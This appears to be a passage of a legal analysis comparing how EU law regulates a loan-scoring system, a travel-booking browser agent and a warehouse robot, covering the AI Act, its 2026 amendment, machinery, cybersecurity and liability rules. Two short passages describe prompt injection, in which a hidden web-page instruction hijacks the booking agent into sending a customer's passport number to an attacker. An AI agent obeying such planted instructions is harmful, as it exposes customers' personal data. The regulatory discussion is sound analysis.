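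The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed them as a draft after the Act's July amendment, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

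### Loan scoring

Suppose the bank's system reads an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score out of 100. A loan officer then makes the decision. Annex III lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, so this system is high-risk unless an exception applies.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a credit-scoring system is not high-risk if it scores only companies or if its main purpose is to detect fraud. The credit must also give access to something essential for the system to be high-risk. Mortgages, ordinary consumer loans and phone contracts are examples, but the draft does not count loans for leisure or travel. If the bank's system scored only holiday loans, it would therefore not be high-risk, but the bank would have to show that the system had no other purpose.

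Article 6(3) also lets providers exempt Annex III systems that have little influence on decisions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, look for patterns in past human decisions, or do preparatory work. A program that sorts applications by type of loan might qualify. A scoring system does not, because the draft treats a specific evaluation of a case as decisive. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles people, including by using personal data to evaluate their finances.

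Involving a loan officer does not change the classification, because under the draft a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". US rules for medical software do nearly the opposite, exempting some programs if a doctor can independently review their advice. The EU's approach seems safer given how often radiologists followed wrong suggestions, although a bank gets no credit under it for having staff who actually reconsider each score.

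Dividing the work among several agents would not help the bank avoid the high-risk requirements, because the draft treats linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If one agent collected documents, another extracted the applicant's income, and a third wrote a recommendation, the first two might qualify for an exemption on their own, but not as part of that system.

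From 2 December 2027, the provider of a high-risk scoring system will have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, and design the system so that it is accurate and secure and people can oversee it. A bank that builds its own scoring system from a general-purpose model is the provider, so it has these duties. As the user, it must also assess how the system affects applicants' fundamental rights and explain its decision to any refused applicant who asks.

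No outside body has to check any of this before the bank starts using the system. For nearly all systems covered by Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

EU data protection law goes further towards treating a score as an action. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

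### Travel booking through a browser

The travel company's agent compares fares, fills in names and passport numbers, and pays. Booking travel is not one of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and the agent is not a safety component of a regulated product. It is therefore not high-risk under the Act, even though it can spend hundreds of euros on the wrong flight.

The booking agent mainly has to meet the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the agent so that people who deal with it directly know it is AI, unless this is obvious. A customer who has opened the app already knows, so the duty matters more if the agent phones a hotel. The duty does not require the agent to identify itself to a website, so it would not resolve a dispute like the one between Amazon and Perplexity. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, so the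 agent may not, for example, use deceptive techniques that push a customer into a seriously harmful purchase.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stop it with a button or a similar procedure. The loan scoring system therefore needs a stop control, but the booking agent does not. This is odd, because a hidden instruction on a web page could make the agent send a customer's passport number to an attacker, while the scoring system cannot send anything to anyone.

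Other laws fill part of this gap. Data protection law requires appropriate security for the passport number. EU payment rules usually require the customer to confirm an online card payment in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint, whether a person or an agent filled in the form. This means that a human must usually approve the action most likely to lose money.

It is less clear whether a general-purpose browser agent is high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent screening job applicants. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules and notes that it could cover chatbots as well as agents.

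The travel company can avoid this problem by describing its agent as a travel agent and restricting it to travel sites. A company that sells a general assistant has a harder choice, because a long list of forbidden uses would make the product less attractive.

### The 2026 amendment

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first formal set of amendments to the AI Act. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

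| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as loan scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components and regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A company that follows a *harmonised standard* is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. Without one, the bank has to work out for itself how accurate a scoring system needs to be. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the rest were still in development.

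Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore introduce a scoring system in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk requirements for as long as it left the design largely unchanged. This loophole is probably smaller for systems built on general-purpose models, because developers replace those models often and switching to a new one could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

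The amendment also clarifies what a safety component is. An AI system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for convenience, efficiency or automation does not, even if it is inside a regulated product.

### A warehouse robot

The robot falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the robot's risks, design it to meet the regulation's health and safety requirements, and complete a conformity assessment before selling it.

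Suppose the robot has two AI components. The general-purpose model plans routes and chooses which box to fetch, while a separate camera network detects people and triggers the brakes. Only the camera network performs a safety function. datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft also gives collision detection in machinery as an example of a safety component.

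The Machinery Regulation always requires an outside assessor for six categories of product. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Another is machinery with such systems built in, although the assessor examines only those systems. The assessor can test a sample of the design, approve and audit the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

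A conventional laser scanner could do the same job as the camera network, but its manufacturer may carry out the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Neither device moves anything, so the camera network faces the stricter procedure because of its machine learning rather than any action it takes.

The Regulation also has requirements for machinery with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy:

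- The risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour after sale.
- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must be able to rely on a year of those records to show compliance.
- It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

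The second requirement legally limits the actions a robot can take, with much the same effect as restricting an industrial robot's planner to tasks that engineers have assessed. Autonomous mobile machines must also have, where relevant, a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". A manufacturer that trains a network and freezes it before sale might argue that the network no longer evolves. If authorities accepted this, many learned safety components would avoid the outside assessment, although a frozen network can be as hard to verify as one still learning.

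The AI Act does not treat every autonomous robot as high-risk, because autonomy is not one of the criteria in Article 6. A robot whose AI only plans routes has no AI safety component. If a robot does have one, the AI is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment.

Since the 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery even then. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. It must do this through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

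The commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That description is fair if the Commission finishes on time, because the AI Act's requirements for other regulated products start on the same date. Until then, robot makers must follow the Machinery Regulation without the extra AI requirements. The list of rules to transfer also omits the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, so the logistics company's own duties will have to come from workplace safety law.

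The AI Act's high-risk rules could still apply to the logistics company if the robot also analyses people. Suppose its cameras measure how quickly each worker packs boxes, and managers use the results to evaluate staff. Annex III lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so this use would be high-risk, although driving a heavy load past the same workers would not be.

### Cybersecurity and liability

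The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including a duty to fix vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a scoring system that a bank builds and runs on its own servers, because the system is not a product for sale. The Act would apply if a software company sold the system for banks to install. Banks are also subject to separate cybersecurity rules.

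The Cyber Resilience Act also applies to a booking agent that comes as a browser or a browser extension. Browsers are classed as "important" products, which face stricter conformity assessment. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which is difficult for a browser agent because prompt injection is well known and has no complete fix. Authorities will have to decide how low the attack success rate must be. An agent that runs entirely on the travel company's website may not be covered, although the same prompt injection could hijack it.

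The warehouse robot is covered, and its maker must also meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on protection against tampering.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each EU country puts its rules into national law. A person who suffers harm must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Under the directive, software counts as a product, including AI. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer cannot avoid liability simply by blaming what the product learned.

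The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. For the three systems, this means:

- An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan has no claim under the directive.
- A traveller with the wrong ticket has no claim either, but would have one if a defective agent had destroyed family photos.
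- A worker whom a defective robot injures can claim against its manufacturer. The logistics company cannot claim for a crushed pallet of stock.

People with other losses must rely on contract, consumer, data protection or discrimination law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make some damages claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Liability law comes closest to singling out systems that act physically, because robots are more likely to injure people. But liability under the directive depends on the type of harm, so a patient could also claim for an injury caused by defective software that only recommended a dose.

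### What determines the category

| | Loan scoring | Travel booking | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system act? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act | High-risk | Mainly transparency | Few provisions apply directly |
| Machinery Regulation | No | No | Yes |
| Outside assessor under AI or machinery law | No | No | For self-evolving safety components |
| Cyber Resilience Act | If sold as software | If supplied as a browser or extension | Yes |

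EU law classifies these systems by intended purpose and product type, and the classification depends little on whether they act. If the bank let its system pay out approved loans automatically, the system would become an agent but stay in the same category of the AI Act. If the travel company removed its agent's ability to pay, so that it could only recommend flights, the transparency duties would still apply. But if the company sold the agent to landlords for checking whether tenants could afford the rent, it would probably become high-risk, even with the same tools.

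Autonomy matters more once a system is in a category. The AI Act requires human oversight of a high-risk system to suit its risks, level of autonomy and context. The bank would therefore need stronger oversight for a system that paid out loans than for one that only produced scores. The Commission also notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating a general-purpose model as posing *systemic risk*, which brings extra duties for the model's developer. These duties could indirectly reduce the booking agent's risks, but they do not cover which permissions the travel company gives the agent.

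Sorting by purpose gives a reasonable result for the loan and the flight. Being refused a mortgage can affect someone for years, and the applicant cannot inspect the model. A wrong flight usually costs a limited amount, and the customer can check the ticket. Sorting by purpose works less well for a browser agent with access to someone's email and bank account, because its worst mistakes could be far more serious than a wrong flight, even if its intended purpose is harmless.

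### Does existing law suffice for agents?

The case for relying on existing law is that the AI Act already covers agents without naming them. Its definitions will not need rewriting each time developers build agents in a new way, and other laws already deal with payments, personal data and defective products. The European Commission agrees about the definitions, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and says it will consider further measures if necessary.

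Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) agree in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act covers agents, and regard the lack of a separate category for them as deliberate. But they conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable *behavioural drift* cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Drift is a change in how a system behaves after release, for example because it has built up a memory of past cases.

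Drift causes legal problems because a conformity assessment covers the system as the provider described it. A later change that the provider did not plan and document in that assessment is a *substantial modification* if it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose, and the system then needs a new assessment. The provider therefore has to know when such a change has occurred, but an agent with a memory can change without anyone editing its code.

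Suppose the bank uses an agent that keeps notes on past applicants. The agent recommended approving 60% of applications when the bank assessed it, but now recommends approving 57%. With 1,000 applications a month, random variation typically moves the rate by about 1.5 percentage points, so a three-point drop is only weak evidence of drift. With 10,000, the typical variation is about 0.5 points and the drop is clearly real, but the bank still would not know whether it came from a change in the agent or in the applicants.

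The bank could check whether the agent is causing the drift by giving it the same test applications every month. If its recommendations changed from month to month by more than they vary between repeated runs, the agent would be the cause. Saved copies of the agent's notes would then help engineers find which notes had changed its behaviour. Without the test results and saved notes, the bank cannot show that the agent it uses still matches the one it assessed.

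The conclusion of Nannini and colleagues therefore does not apply to the travel agent, which is not high-risk, or to a scoring system with no memory and a fixed model. For industrial machines, the technical report TR 5469 similarly allows AI to keep learning in use only if engineers have isolated it from the safety function. It seems sensible to prevent a bank from using a loan agent if the bank cannot tell how the agent has changed.

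Providers need more guidance on where to draw the line. When the paper appeared in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The draft guidelines of May cover how to classify linked agents but not drift. Nannini and colleagues also cite a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit, concluded that the coming standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

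Their practical advice would help even without new guidance. They advise providers to start by listing every external action the agent can take, its data, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. An agent that issues refunds mainly triggers transparency and data protection rules, while a similarly designed agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. They also recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the language model, as Singapore's framework does with its structural controls.

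The larger gap is in the rules for agents that are not high-risk. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission justifies the Act by saying that earlier laws gave some protection but were insufficient for the specific challenges of AI. The same argument now applies to browser agents. The Act covers them, but for an agent with a harmless purpose it does not require logs, limits on permissions or a way to stop it.

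The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas, which do not include shopping, travel or managing someone's inbox. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act again to make access to accounts or the power to spend money a reason for stricter rules.
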